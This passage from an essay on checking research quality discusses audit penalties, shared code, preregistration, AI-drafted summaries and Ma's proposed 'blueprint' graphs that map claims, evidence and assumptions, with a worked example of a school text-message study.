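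The size of the penalty doesn't affect that fraction. If the penalty is ten times larger, the journal can audit about a tenth as often, but each mistake hurts an honest author about ten times as much. Only more accurate audits improve the fraction. A journal in a hard-to-check field could therefore penalize only faults it can prove, such as invented references or code that doesn't produce the published figures, and leave its authors' conclusions to ordinary criticism.

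The calculation assumes that authors know their paper is bad and submit it as a gamble. Many people who submit slop believe that it's sound, and a penalty would work on them by giving them a reason to check. Taxation provides good evidence on audits. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues had tax officials audit randomly chosen people, who then declared more income the following year. The increase was in income that people reported themselves. They hardly ever understated income that employers or banks had already reported, because the tax office could see it without an audit.

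### Asking for work that is easier to check

Shared data and code do something similar for research. The American Journal of Political Science has required them since 2015 for articles with statistical results, and has someone rerun the analysis before publication. AI agents can now do much of that work, as the attempt to reproduce ICML papers showed, provided that authors release what the agents need. But medical researchers may be unable to publish patients' records, and a team that shares data it spent ten years collecting may see others publish from it first.

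Preregistration makes it harder to hide tests that failed. Authors publish their plan before they see the results, and in a registered report the journal also decides whether to accept the study before the results are known. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Some of the difference may be because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. Preregistration would do less about the formulaic health papers, because their data are already public. An author can run 100 tests, find the five that look significant, and then register a plan to run one of them.

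Shorter documents are easier to check because a few spot checks cover more of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues propose having AI summarise each paper under four headings: the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence offered. Each paper's authors correct its summary, which takes about half an hour, and other authors rank the summaries in sets of ten. Astronomers applying to use the ALMA telescope in Chile already rank one another's short proposals this way. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings followed much the same broad patterns as those of expert panels. This suggests that such rankings can help people choose what to read, but someone still has to check the evidence in the full paper.

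### Blueprints

Ma wants authors to publish a "blueprint" of their argument alongside the ordinary paper. This is a graph whose nodes are claims, evidence, assumptions and so on, and whose arrows show how they bear on one another. It is meant to save checkers time, since much of a checker's time goes into working out which evidence supports which claim.

Suppose a county tests weekly text messages in 20 schools and compares those schools with 20 others. A blueprint of the study might contain these points.

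| Point | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Evidence | Pregnancy rates fell 5% more in the schools with messages |
| A1 | Assumption | Without messages, rates in both groups would have changed equally |
| A2 | Assumption | Clinics recorded pregnancies equally well for both groups |
| S1 | Synthesis | E1, A1 and A2 together support C1 |
| C1 | Claim | The messages reduced pregnancies in these schools |
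| A3 | Assumption | Teenagers elsewhere would respond in the same way |
| S2 | Synthesis | C1 and A3 together support C2 |
| C2 | Claim | Messages would reduce pregnancies across the county |
| R1 | Risk | Several schools with messages also hired a nurse that year (raised against C1) |

The synthesis points matter because none of the three items behind C1 supports it alone. A statistician could check A1 against earlier years' figures while someone at a clinic checks A2, and neither would have to read the whole paper. A reviewer who knows about the nurses can attach R1 directly to C1, and the authors have to answer it there or weaken the claim. Readers can follow the arrows to see that C2 is also in doubt. In an ordinary paper, the nurses might appear in a paragraph on limitations and the conclusion might ignore them.

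Software can flag some structural faults, such as a claim that the author has marked as supported although nothing points to it. It can't judge whether E1 is good evidence. Ma took the idea from Lean, where mathematicians use similar graphs to divide a long proof among many people, including non-experts. Lean can confirm that each piece of a proof is correct, but no program can do that for A1.

Ma has built a prototype that people and AI agents can edit together, and has used it to map his own paper. He says researchers still need to test whether blueprints save checkers time or help them find more errors, and to measure how long authors take to make them. If a blueprint took ten hours to make and saved each careful reader one hour, it would take ten careful readers to recover that time, and many papers have only their three reviewers. AI could do much of the drafting, so fewer readers would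 be needed. Ma acknowledges that journals might demand blueprints without reducing reviewers' work. He also expects blueprints to work poorly for interpretive research such as ethnography.

An AI system can produce a convincing blueprint as easily as a convincing paper. Ma responds that specific commitments are easier to challenge than prose. That seems right for a claim that cites the wrong evidence, but specificity doesn't help with omissions. If the health officer's report left out four studies that found no effect, its blueprint would leave them out too, and every arrow in it could still be correct.

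Blueprints might be most useful for comparing many papers. If ten safety papers each listed "the model doesn't recognise the test" as an assumption, a simple search would show that they all depended on it, and readers would know not to count them as ten independent results. The search would miss an assumption so widely accepted that none of the papers listed it.
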